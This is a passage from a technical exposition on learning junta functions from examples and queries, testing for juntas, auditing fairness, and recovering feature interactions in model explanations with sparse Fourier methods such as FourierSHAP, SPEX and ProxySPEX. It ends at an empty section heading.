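A lender's form may have a hundred questions even though the decision depends on only five of the answers. Such a rule is a 5-junta. A complete explanation of it lists the five relevant features and gives the decision for each of their 32 settings. Friedgut's theorem gives a condition under which a short list nearly suffices, but the investigator must still find that list among the 75,287,520 possible sets of five features. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003), in *Learning Juntas*, call this the most important open question about learning from uniform random examples.

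### Data and computing time

The problem doesn't require much data. Suppose an investigator has N random examples and accepts any k-junta that agrees with all of them. A junta that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes this check with probability at most (1 - ε)^N, which is less than e^(-εN). The number of k-juntas is at most C(n, k), the number of sets of k features, times the 2^(2^k) ways to fill in the table. So with probability at least 1 - δ, every junta that passes has error at most ε when

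N = (ln C(n, k) + 2^k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Since ln C(n, k) is at most k ln n, N grows roughly as 2^k + k log n. For five features among a hundred, about 450 examples give 90% accuracy with 99% confidence. Mossel and colleagues use an argument which shows that two different 5-juntas disagree on at least 1/32 of inputs, so setting ε = 1/32 identifies the rule exactly and requires about 1,440 examples.

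Even queries can't reduce the data requirement much. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) gives a lower bound proportional to 2^k + log n on the queries any method needs to reach 80% accuracy. The rows of the table are independent, so an investigator can only guess a row that no query has covered. Bshouty and Costa point out in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (2017) that learning a single "and" of k conditions exactly already takes 2^k queries.

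The computation is harder. The simplest search takes each set of five features, sorts the examples into 32 groups by their values on those features, and discards the set if any group contains both decisions. With 1,440 examples, this takes about 10^11 steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. But the number of sets grows roughly as n^k. For ten relevant features among a thousand, 7,700 examples are still enough for 90% accuracy, but there are 2.6 × 10^23 sets to check. At a billion sets per second, the search would take eight million years.

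### Binary search with queries

Queries make most of this computation unnecessary. Mossel and colleagues credit the basic method to Blum and Langley. The method takes two inputs with different decisions and changes the first into the second, one feature at a time. The decision must change at some step, and the feature changed at that step is relevant. Binary search finds such a step without running the model on every input along the way.

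Suppose a loan form has eight questions and the loan rule uses only the first three. The rule refuses an applicant who answers "no" to everything and approves one who answers "yes" to everything.

1. Submit a form with "yes" to questions 1 to 4 only. The rule approves it, so a relevant feature lies among these four.
2. Submit a form with "yes" to questions 1 and 2 only. The rule approves this too, so a relevant feature lies among these two.
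3. Submit a form with "yes" to question 1 only. The rule refuses it. This form differs from the previous one only in feature 2, so feature 2 is relevant.

Each query halves the number of features on which the two forms differ. A hundred features therefore take at most 7 queries, and a million take at most 20.

To find the other relevant features, the investigator fixes the known ones at each combination of values and runs the model on random settings of the rest. If a combination produces both decisions, another binary search finds a new relevant feature. In the example, fixing feature 2 at "no" leaves the rule "features 1 and 3 both hold". When every combination gives a constant decision, the list is complete and those decisions fill in the table. The random runs are reliable because a k-junta that isn't constant gives each decision on at least a 1/2^k fraction of inputs.

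For five features among a hundred, fewer than 1,400 runs are enough for 99% confidence, and at most 35 of them are binary-search steps. Searching among a million features would take only 65 more runs. The total for a hundred features is close to the 1,440 random examples needed for exact identification, so the main advantage is less computation.

### The fastest known search from random examples

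Many juntas are also easy to learn from random examples. If changing a feature to "yes" never makes the decision less favorable, every relevant feature has a nonzero single-feature coefficient. The smallest of these in the loan rule is 1/4, so about 1,270 examples are enough to pick out its three features from a hundred. Most other rules also have at least one nonzero single-feature coefficient, which gives the investigator a starting point. If someone fills in a five-feature table at random, the chance that any given feature's coefficient is zero is only 14%.

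The difficult rules resemble parities, which have zero coefficients on all small sets. Mossel and colleagues found the first algorithm to reduce the exponent of exhaustive search by a constant factor. The algorithm only has to find one relevant feature, because the investigator can then split the examples by that feature's value and repeat the search on each part. It searches for this feature in two ways.

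The first is a Fourier search, which estimates the coefficient of every set of up to t features in time about n^t. If a coefficient is nonzero, every feature in its set is relevant.

The second search uses arithmetic modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. With "yes" and "approve" coded as 1, every rule is a sum of "and" terms. The loan rule is a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₁a₂a₃, and a parity is the sum of its features. If no term has more than s features, there are about n^s possible terms, and each example gives one linear equation for which of them appear in the rule. Gaussian elimination solves N such equations in about N^ω steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication (multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N^ω steps). Since N is about n^s here, the search takes about n^(ωs) steps.

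One of the two searches always succeeds. Suppose the rule approves exactly half of all inputs, so its constant term is zero, and the coefficients of all sets of 1 to t - 1 features are also zero. Multiplying the rule by the parity of all k relevant features moves each coefficient to the complementary set, so the product has Fourier degree at most k - t. Its degree modulo 2 is also at most k - t, because a rule's degree modulo 2 never exceeds its Fourier degree. Undoing the multiplication adds only single-feature terms, so the original rule has no modulo-2 term with more than k - t features unless it is the full parity, whose terms are single features. Mossel and colleagues prove that if the rule doesn't approve exactly half of all inputs, some set of at most 2k/3 features has a nonzero coefficient.

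An example is the exclusive-or of seven features with the "and" of three others. On a form with a hundred questions, the Fourier method would have to search up to sets of seven, and there are 16 billion of those. The modulo-2 method would have to solve for 166,751 unknowns by elimination, which is a large computation but a feasible one.

The running time is lowest when the two searches take the same time, which happens when t = ω(k - t). The total running time is then about n^(ωk/(ω+1)), or n^(0.70k) with the value of ω known in 2003.

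*Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* (Valiant, 2012) made the Fourier search faster. A parity of t features is the product of two parities of t/2 features. If the rule correlates with the full parity, then one half multiplied by the decision correlates with the other half. The search then needs to find one correlated pair among about n^(t/2) columns of data. Comparing every pair would again take time n^t, so Valiant sums random groups of columns and compares the groups by fast matrix multiplication. A refined version takes time about n^(ωt/3). Balancing this against the modulo-2 search gives t = 3k/4 and a total time of about n^(ωk/4).

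| Search | Exponent of n, divided by k | ω = 3 (schoolbook) | ω = 2.376 | ω = 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mossel and colleagues, error-free decisions | ω/(ω + 1) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Valiant, error-free decisions | ω/4 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Valiant, decisions with random errors | ω/3 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The last column reflects a 2026 result by OpenAI, which proved that ω is at most 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers, down from the previous record of 2.371177. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) extended the bound to every field, including arithmetic modulo 2, which the second search uses, and formalised their proof in Lean. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI followed on 24 November with a 111-page proof, partly machine-checked, that ω is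 exactly 9/4. Faster matrix multiplication can therefore bring little or no further improvement, and it can't provide the n^(2k/3) algorithm that Mossel and colleagues said would follow from multiplying matrices in quadratic time.

These exponents are of little use for predicting running times in practice. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) constructs an explicit algorithm with an exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4, but calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. With schoolbook multiplication, Valiant's formula for decisions with errors gives no speedup over trying every set.

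In November 2025, Valiant's method was still the fastest for error-free decisions, according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). The *OpenAI Math Collection* listed no title on learning juntas in October 2026.

### Why averages don't reveal a parity

A lower bound explains why so many methods fail on parities. It applies to any method that uses examples only through statistical queries. A statistical query asks for the population average of some quantity between -1 and +1, such as the decision times feature 7, and the answer may be off by up to τ. (This is different from a query to the model.) Mossel and colleagues show that a method that learns k-juntas with q statistical queries must satisfy

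q/τ² ≥ C(n, k).

Suppose the rule is the parity of an unknown set of k features. The part of a statistical query's average that depends on the decision is then the Fourier coefficient, on that set, of a function the investigator chose. By Parseval's identity, the squares of that function's coefficients sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² sets can have coefficients larger than τ in magnitude. For every other set, replacing the coefficient with zero keeps the answer within the query's tolerance τ. A single query may therefore rule out only 1/τ² candidates out of C(n, k).

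Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. The number of statistical queries times the number of examples per query is thus at least about C(n, k), so these methods can't take much less total work than exhaustive search. This also affects gradient descent, because each step uses an average over a batch of examples. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) cites results that gradient descent with limited precision needs n^(Ω(k)) steps to learn a parity of k features, where Ω(k) means at least a constant times k. The bound doesn't cover training on very small batches, which can in principle extract information from individual examples.

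Gaussian elimination also avoids the bound, because it treats each example as an exact equation. On a form with a hundred questions, it can identify any parity from slightly more than a hundred examples. But it fails when the recorded decisions contain errors. With a thousand features and a 10% error rate, the probability that a thousand examples are all correct is about 2 × 10^-46. The data still contain enough information to identify the parity, but finding it becomes computationally hard. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that when k is much smaller than n, no known algorithm learns a noisy parity of k of n features in time n^(o(k)), where the exponent grows more slowly than k.

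Noisy parities matter even if an investigator never expects a model's rule to be a parity. The loan rule's coefficient on x₂x₃ is 1/4, so the rule agrees with that parity on 62.5% of inputs, much like a parity with a 37.5% error rate. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (Beretta, 2025) describes how Feldman and colleagues used this resemblance to reduce learning juntas to learning noisy parities. They add random noise that cancels all but one of the junta's coefficients, then give the result to an algorithm for noisy parities. A fast algorithm for noisy parities would therefore learn all juntas quickly. If the decisions contain random errors, a fast algorithm for juntas would also learn noisy parities, because a noisy parity is itself a noisy junta. For error-free decisions, this reduction doesn't show that juntas are hard to learn.

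### Checking whether a short list is enough

An investigator who already suspects five features can check them with few queries. The test runs the model on a random input, redraws the other 95 features at random, and runs the model again. If a fraction c of these pairs have different decisions, the best table for the five features has an error rate between c/2 and c. This is because, if the rarer decision has share m in one of the 32 settings, the best table is wrong there with probability m, and two independent draws differ with probability 2m(1 - m), which lies between m and 2m. If redrawing the other features changes 2% of decisions, some 5-junta on these features agrees with the model on 98% to 99% of inputs.

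This test measures the combined effect of all the discarded features without measuring each one's influence separately. Like the noise test, it needs about 26,500 pairs to estimate c to within 0.01, but the result applies only to the chosen list of features.

Junta testing checks whether a rule is a k-junta, meaning that it depends on at most k features, whichever they are. A standard tester must accept every k-junta with probability at least 2/3, and reject with at least the same probability any rule that differs from every k-junta on at least a fraction ε of inputs. Tal and Yuan (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, give the best known bound, due to Blais, as a constant times (k log k + k/ε) queries, which doesn't depend on the total number of features on the form.

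*Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tester. Its central step divides the features at random into about k² blocks, runs the binary search on whole blocks instead of single features, and rejects if it finds more than k relevant blocks. A k-junta never fails this step, because its relevant features occupy at most k blocks. The length of the search depends on the number of blocks, so it doesn't grow with n.

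Real models are rarely exact juntas. A network may use only five features on 99.9% of inputs and all its features on the rest. The standard guarantee doesn't cover such a model, and the tester may reject it after finding a sixth relevant block. A tolerant tester must accept rules that differ from some k-junta on at most a fraction ε₁ of inputs and reject those that differ from every k-junta on at least a fraction ε₂. It can't reject a rule just because it finds an extra relevant feature, since an acceptable rule may have many features with tiny influences.

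With known methods, this greatly increases the number of queries testing needs. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives a tolerant tester for any fixed gap between ε₁ and ε₂ that makes 2^(k^(1/3)) queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The tester is adaptive, meaning it chooses each query based on earlier answers. Non-adaptive testers, which fix all their queries in advance, need about 2^(√k), so adaptivity provably reduces the number of queries.

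Tal and Yuan prove that even adaptive testers need k^(Ω(log k)) queries, which is more than polynomial in k, when ε₁ = 1/2 - 1/k and ε₂ = 1/2 - 1/(2k²). With k = 10, the tester must decide whether the best ten features predict 60% of decisions or only 50.5%. The proof hides a junta in each hard rule. For each setting of the k features, the rule gives the same decision on a collection of widely separated inputs and random decisions everywhere else, so a tester that compares nearby inputs gets only random decisions.

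The bound matters little for explanation, because nobody would explain a model with features that predict it barely better than chance. The more relevant case is distinguishing a rule within 1% of a junta from one that is 49% away from every junta. Tal and Yuan report that nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for this case or found a tester much faster than that of Chen, Patel and Servedio.

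### Logged decisions and live access

These results suggest that an auditor with live access to a lender's system has a large advantage over one who has only the archive. But the examples in an archive aren't uniformly random, which can make the second auditor's task easier or harder.

A parity can be much easier to find when its features have unequal odds of being "yes" or "no", because each feature then correlates with the parity's output. Suppose the rule is the parity of five features among a hundred, all independent. If each feature is "yes" 75% of the time, about 81,000 examples are enough to find the five by their correlations alone. At 60%, the number rises to about 48 million, and at 50% the correlations are zero.

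Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025), in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, call the hardness result "extremely brittle" for this reason and extend the method to correlated features. When features are correlated, an irrelevant one, such as owning a car, may correlate with the decision only because it correlates with income. Their algorithm compares applicants who give the same answers on the features directly linked to car ownership. Within such a group, an irrelevant feature has no correlation with the decision, while a relevant one typically has some in at least one group. The proof requires slight random shifts in how common each feature is. It also requires every combination of features to be possible, which excludes one-hot codes and duplicate boxes. No comparable guarantee exists for arbitrary populations, where Beretta cites a proof that learning k-juntas from examples takes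 time n^(Ω(k)) under a standard complexity assumption.

The lender's archive might contain only approved applications. If the original applicants were uniformly distributed, the approved ones follow a junta distribution, in which an applicant's probability depends on only k features. Beretta gives an algorithm that learns such distributions to within ε with about (k/ε²)(2^k + log n) examples, but its running time grows as n^k. He also proves that learning junta distributions in general is computationally equivalent to learning noisy parities, up to factors polynomial in 2^k and n. One direction of the proof discards the noisy-parity examples with one of the two labels, as this lender does with refusals. A much faster general method for approval-only archives with errors would therefore be a breakthrough on noisy parity.

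An archive that includes revised applications may be far more useful. Cornacchia and colleagues study examples from a random walk, in which each input either repeats the previous one or changes a single random feature. If the decision changes, the feature that changed is relevant. For a parity of five features among a hundred, where a feature changes at half the steps, recording these events finds all five after about 460 steps on average. Researchers already knew that random walks make juntas easy to learn, but Cornacchia and colleagues show that a two-layer network can learn them this way through gradient training, without a separate procedure for finding the relevant features.

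The training compares the change in the network's output between consecutive inputs with the change in the true decision. For a parity, the change in a feature times the change in the decision still averages to zero, but the square of that product has a positive average for relevant features and is always zero for irrelevant ones. For fixed k, the number of examples needed grows almost linearly with the number of features. However, the theorem's bound also contains a factor of 1/ε^18, where the failure probability is proportional to ε, so it guarantees nothing at practical sample sizes. Training on large batches with standard loss functions doesn't have the same advantage, because those losses don't depend on the order of the examples. Real applicants also don't choose at random which answers to revise, so features that nobody can change would remain untested.

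Live access also has limits. Suppose a learner must either find a junta whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible or report that the data violate its assumption of uniform inputs. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) proves that this takes time n^(Ω(k)) even with queries, if sparse noisy parities are as hard to learn as researchers believe.

An auditor may also have to submit all test applications in one batch, which makes the testing non-adaptive. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) summarises how many queries junta testing needs when the error rate is measured on an unknown population instead of uniform inputs. Adaptive testers need only about (k log k)/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε, while non-adaptive ones need at least about 2^(k/3).

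An archive and live access are most useful together when approvals are rare. If a rule approves only when twenty features all hold, random queries produce an approval about once in a million runs, and a standard junta test can't distinguish the rule from "refuse everyone". Chen, Pires and colleagues measure error relative to the number of approved inputs and give the tester random approved inputs along with queries. Testing for a k-junta then takes about k/ε queries and samples in total, up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly the same as in the standard setting. The archive also helps the binary search by supplying the approved file and the refused file it starts from. On a form with a hundred questions, the search then needs at most seven test applications to identify a feature that the decision depends on.

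## Recovering interactions by querying the model

Many models depend a little on every feature, so no short list of features describes them, but a few large coefficients may still account for most of their spectral weight. By Parseval's identity, a yes/no rule has at most 1/θ² coefficients larger than θ in absolute value, or 100 for θ = 0.1. For a form with a hundred questions, finding them means searching 2^100 sets of questions, or about 10^30. An investigator who can choose the inputs can measure the combined weight of a huge family of sets at once instead of checking each set separately.

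### Splitting the sets into buckets

Goldreich and Levin published the classic search in 1989, for use in cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour applied it to learning decision trees in 1993. It starts with all the sets of features in one bucket and goes through the features in order:

1. Split every bucket in two, according to whether its sets contain the next feature.
2. Estimate the spectral weight of each new bucket.
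3. Discard the buckets whose weight is below about θ².

After the last feature, each remaining bucket contains a single set. A coefficient larger than θ always survives, because every bucket that contains it weighs more than θ². The weights of all the buckets sum to 1, so only about 1/θ² buckets can survive a round.

The second step needs queries. Suppose that after k rounds a bucket contains the sets whose members among the first k features are exactly S. The investigator draws random answers to the remaining questions and copies them onto two forms, then fills in the first k questions at random, independently on each form. The product of the model's two outputs, multiplied by the value of x_S on each form, averages to the bucket's weight. This works because multiplying the output by x_S and averaging over the first k answers cancels every parity outside the bucket, leaving a function of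 the remaining features whose coefficients are those in the bucket. The two forms give independent estimates of this function at the same point, so their product averages to the function's mean square, which by Parseval's identity is the sum of its squared coefficients. An archive of random examples rarely contains such pairs, since two random forms almost never agree on dozens of questions.

For the loan rule, the first split gives a weight of 3/4 to the sets that contain feature 1 and 1/4 to the others. The 3/4 is feature 1's influence. Splitting on feature 2 gives 5/8 to the sets with feature 1 but not 2, and 1/8 to each of the other three buckets. Splitting on feature 3 isolates the eight coefficients, with a weight of 9/16 for {1} and 1/16 for each of the other seven sets. If the form has 97 more questions that the rule doesn't use, every later split puts all of a bucket's weight on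 the side without the new feature. With θ = 1/4, all eight sets remain at the end, and with θ = 1/2, only {1} does.

The number of runs grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but it also grows as 1/θ⁴. For a hundred features and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 23 million runs at θ = 1/4 and about a billion at θ = 0.1, if one batch of pairs serves all the buckets in a round. A billion runs would take 17 minutes for a simple formula evaluated a million times per second, but 32 years for a language model that takes a second per run.

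Kushilevitz and Mansour's result on trees holds because the absolute values of the coefficients of a decision tree with s leaves add up to at most s. The coefficients smaller than ε/s therefore carry at most ε of the weight in total. For the tree with 64 leaves discussed earlier and ε = 0.05, at most 82,000 coefficients are at least ε/s in absolute value. The low-degree algorithm would have to go through 19 trillion sets to find them.

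Queries also remove the difficulty with noisy parities. If each run of the model returns the wrong decision with probability 10%, independently of the others, the measured weight of the bucket that contains the true parity is 0.8² = 0.64 instead of 1, and the search still finds the parity. No known algorithm can find a noisy parity quickly from random examples.

### Auditing group fairness

*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) uses the bucket search to audit models for fairness and robustness. It measures group fairness as the gap between two groups' approval rates. If the features are independent and each is "yes" half the time, the gap for a feature equals the size of its single-feature coefficient. The loan rule approves half of the applicants with a guarantor and a quarter of those without one, so the gap is 1/4.

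An auditor who already knows which group to check needs only one coefficient, not a search, and could equally compare the two approval rates directly. Ajarra and colleagues' bound on the number of samples needed for group fairness grows as 1/ε², the same rate as for direct comparison. A search is more useful for finding groups that nobody thought to check. If a lender approves only applicants who have exactly one of two sensitive features, approval rates don't differ by either feature alone, but the coefficient on the pair has size 1.

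In tests with three kinds of model on three datasets, their auditor estimated the gap more accurately than uniform sampling in all nine combinations. For a logistic regression on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the average error was 0.006 instead of 0.077. There are several reasons to treat these results with caution:

- The equation they print for the gap includes the squares of all the coefficients on sets that contain the sensitive feature. With two groups of equal size and a rule that approves half of all applicants and ignores group membership, it gives a gap of √2 instead of 0.
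- For two of the three models, the reported errors on COMPAS and on a dataset of student grades are identical to three decimals, which suggests a copying mistake.
- In the robustness test, uniform sampling with 1,000 samples had an error of 0.333. Sampling error in a proportion estimated from even 500 pairs is typically around 0.02, so most of the 0.333 must have another cause. One candidate is that their formula for the probability of a changed decision is really the average product of the two outputs, which is 1 minus twice that probability.

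One of their theorems is useful regardless of how good the experiments are. An auditor might fit a simpler function, called a surrogate, to the model and measure the gap between the two groups in the surrogate's decisions. The theorem shows that the error in this gap is at most the surrogate's error rate divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If the surrogate is wrong about 2% of applicants and the smaller group makes up 5%, the gap can be off by as much as 0.4.

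### Making coefficients collide

The bucket search has to finish one round before it can choose the buckets for the next. Sparse Walsh-Hadamard transforms get many buckets from a single batch of runs. The investigator sets up b two-valued switches and makes each feature the product of a random selection of them. Every parity of features then becomes a parity of switches. Running the model on all 2^b settings and applying the ordinary transform gives 2^b numbers, each of which is the sum of the coefficients that have become the same parity of switches. (HashWH, the training penalty described earlier, uses the same sums.)

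For example, take two switches u₁ and u₂ and set x₁ = u₁, x₂ = u₂ and x₃ = u₁u₂. The product x₂x₃ also equals u₁, so its coefficient collides with that of x₁. The table shows all the collisions for the loan rule. Its last column gives the sums from a second batch, in which the investigator flips feature 2 on every input, reversing the sign of every coefficient on a set that contains feature 2.

| Parity of switches | Colliding terms | Sum | Sum with feature 2 flipped |
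|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant, x₁x₂x₃ | 1/4 - 1/4 = 0 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 |
| u₁ | x₁, x₂x₃ | 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 | 3/4 - 1/4 = 1/2 |
| u₂ | x₂, x₁x₃ | 1/4 - 1/4 = 0 | -1/4 - 1/4 = -1/2 |
| u₁u₂ | x₃, x₁x₂ | 1/4 - 1/4 = 0 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 |

After the first four runs, the rule looks like "approve if feature 1 holds". The second batch shows that this is wrong, because a bucket's value changes in size, and a coefficient alone in its bucket could change only in sign.

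Eight coefficients are too many for four buckets. When there are many more buckets than large coefficients, most of the large ones are alone in their buckets, and flipping features then identifies their sets. Suppose a bucket holds only the coefficient 0.6 on {2, 5}. Flipping feature 2 throughout the batch changes the sum to -0.6, as does flipping feature 5, while flipping any other feature changes nothing. One batch for each feature is enough to identify the set, and a decoder can use far fewer batches if each one flips many features at once.

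### One transform for many explanations

*Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) introduces FourierSHAP, which applies a sparse transform to the global function and reuses the result to explain every decision. The method relies on a short formula for the Shapley values of a single parity x_S. It compares the applicant with one background case and counts the features in S on which they differ. If the count is even, the parity has the same value for both, and every feature has a Shapley value of 0. If the count is odd, the parity changes by +2 or -2, and the formula divides this change equally among the differing features in S. FourierSHAP averages these values over the background cases, multiplies them by the parity's coefficient and adds up the results for all the parities to get the Shapley values for the decision. With n features,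 k coefficients and D background cases, this takes time proportional to nkD and requires no further runs of the model.

Gorji and colleagues tested FourierSHAP on neural networks and tree-based models for the three protein datasets and the computing-time dataset described earlier. It was 10 to 10,000 times faster than an improved version of KernelSHAP. In three of four settings, it was also more accurate than FastSHAP, which trains a second network to output Shapley values. The transform itself took from about ten seconds to several minutes, so the method is worthwhile when someone has many decisions to explain. For tree-based models with known structure, the transform is exact and requires no sampling. The conference version, *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025), keeps the same two stages. *SHAP Zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with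 Near-Zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, 2025) applies the idea to models of guide RNA, DNA repair and proteins.

Gorji and colleagues measured the transform's accuracy on uniformly random bit strings. This is a weak test for two of the four datasets, GB1 and SGEMM, because they use one-hot codes, so most bit strings are not valid inputs. The paper also includes a more relevant check, which compares the final Shapley values with those from KernelSHAP, run until its values stopped changing.

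### SPEX: decoding interactions in text and images

A language model is not naturally a single function on a fixed set of bits, so Kang and colleagues apply a sparse transform to the masking function of one input at a time. Their method, SPEX, assigns features to switches in three independent ways, and in most experiments it uses eight switches, which have 2^8 = 256 settings. If a masking function has 100 large coefficients, each has about a 68% chance of being alone in its bucket under one assignment, and about a 97% chance of being alone under at least one of the three.

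A BCH code, a classic error-correcting code, determines which features to flip in each batch. When a coefficient is alone in its bucket, each flipped batch shows whether an odd number of the features in that coefficient's set were flipped, which is one bit of information. The code ensures that any two different sets of up to five features give different strings of bits. For a hundred features, this takes 40 flipped batches, which give 40 bits. The minimum would be 27 bits, because there are about 79 million such sets.

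SPEX then recovers the coefficients as follows:

1. Transform each batch, and round the ratio between each bucket's flipped and unflipped sums to +1 or -1.
2. Decode the resulting bits into a set of features. Small coefficients in the same bucket act as noise and can make some bits wrong. Decoding is certain to succeed if the number of wrong bits plus the size of the set is at most five, so a set of three features tolerates two errors. A second version of the decoder also tries reversing the least certain bits.
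3. Check that the decoded set belongs in that bucket, which catches most false results.
4. Estimate the coefficient from all the batches and subtract it from its bucket under each of the three assignments. This may leave another coefficient alone in one of those buckets, so the decoder tries again until it finds nothing new.

The terms that remain form the surrogate. For s interactions of at most d features, the computation grows as s·d·n, apart from a logarithmic factor, while the computation for methods that list every interaction grows as n^d. With n = 1,000 and d = 5, there are about eight trillion sets of exactly five features. The number of model runs grows only with log n. At n = 100, the design needs 3 · 256 · 41 = 31,488 runs with eight switches, or 7,872 with six. Butler and colleagues say that interactions of up to five features need about 20,000 runs. All the runs can be done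 in parallel because no mask depends on an earlier output.

This takes far fewer runs than the billion the bucket search needs, but SPEX has no comparable guarantee. Kang and colleagues modified an earlier sparse transform that had failed on all their problems, and they left the theory of the modified version to later work.

### What SPEX found

In the tests, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified 160 film reviews. A Llama model with three billion parameters answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 from DROP, which requires counting, sorting or doing arithmetic with information in a paragraph. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two tasks. The table gives the average faithfulness on 10,000 random test masks per input. Banzhaf values represent the methods that score single features, and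 Faith-Banzhaf indices represent the methods that list every interaction, up to the largest size that was practical to compute.

| Task | Features | SPEX | Banzhaf | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | too slow |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
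| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

Kang and colleagues report that SPEX improves on single-feature methods by up to 20% on long inputs. Across all groups with at least 16 features, the difference ranges from 0.04 to 0.29. Where listing every interaction is practical, SPEX does about as well as methods that list them all, and sometimes slightly worse, so its advantage is that it still works on longer inputs. The results for very short inputs provide little evidence because the test masks largely repeat the ones used for fitting. For 8 to 11 features, the design requires 16,128 runs, but at most 2,048 different masks exist.

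The surrogates were small, averaging about 370 terms for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest, which is fewer than the number of words in the longest reviews. SPEX probably missed more interactions in longer reviews, because the number of buckets stayed the same while faithfulness fell. The lower count therefore doesn't mean that longer reviews involve fewer interactions.

HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. The ten strongest interactions found by SPEX overlapped more with the labelled sentences than the ten strongest found by two methods that list all interactions of up to three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

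Kang and colleagues divided a photograph into 48 patches, blurred random selections of them and measured how likely a vision-language model was to repeat its original answer, "A dog playing with a basketball." Patches showing the dog and patches showing the ball interacted positively, meaning that together they raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Different parts of the dog interacted negatively, because one part makes another redundant. Kang and colleagues take the positive interactions as a sign that the model understands the dog and the ball as parts of one scene. The score was a logarithm of probability, so the dog and the ball would have shown no interaction if each had multiplied the probability by an independent factor. The result therefore shows that their effects depend on each other, but it can't show that the model represents "playing".

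### ProxySPEX: reading the spectrum from decision trees

Twenty thousand runs are practical for a small classifier but not for a large model. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, reaches the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many runs. It runs the model on random masks, fits boosted decision trees to the outputs, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. With 100 features, the tests would use about 1,300 to 5,300 masks.

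Reading the coefficients from a tree is exact and fast. If the tree first reads feature i, and N and Y are the expansions of its "no" and "yes" branches, then the whole tree is

(N + Y)/2 + x_i (N - Y)/2.

In the loan rule's natural tree, N is the constant 1 and Y is the expansion of "at least one of features 2 and 3", so the formula gives 3/4 for x₁ and -1/4 for x₁x₂, as before. Applying the formula from the leaves upwards and adding up the trees gives the full spectrum. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and can then refit them to the model's outputs. About 200 coefficients were enough for film reviews and captioned images.

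#### The hierarchy among interactions

Boosted trees work well because when a set of features has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients of a masking function, removed one feature at a time from each set, and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. On film reviews and captioned images, this was true of more than 80% of the smaller sets. A tree can find x₁x₂ easily if x₁ has a coefficient of its own, because splitting on feature 1 improves the fit, and the effect of feature 2 then differs between the two branches.

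The 80% figure has two weaknesses. The spectra came from SPEX, so they include only interactions that SPEX can find. The figure also lacks a comparison with chance, which matters because every pair passes the test automatically if the largest coefficients include all the single features.

ProxySPEX struggles without a hierarchy. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten parities of five random features each and found that boosted trees fitted it poorly, since no single split improves the fit. ProxySPEX draws its masks uniformly at random, so it loses the main advantage of queries over random examples and has the same difficulty as other methods that try to find a parity from averages. SPEX avoids this difficulty in principle, because its decoder doesn't build large sets from smaller ones.

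#### Comparisons and costs

On four datasets with 60 to 512 features per input, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear fit with a penalty that sets small slopes to zero. SPEX, tested with the same limited numbers of masks, was competitive with LASSO only at the largest numbers. ProxySPEX reduced computing time by less than it reduced the number of model runs, because fitting the trees also takes time. It was about three times as fast as SPEX for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, a larger model that matches images with captions.

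A faithful surrogate can still give inaccurate Shapley values. In Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison of estimators, described earlier, Shapley values taken directly from boosted trees had an average rank of 5.0, behind a linear fit at 3.25. If the model isn't a sum of small trees, the error may remain even with unlimited runs, so OddSHAP refits the terms it takes from the trees. FourierSHAP ranked last, at 9.1, but the comparison gave each explanation its own allotment of runs, so FourierSHAP couldn't reuse one transform across many inputs.

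#### Training images and attention heads

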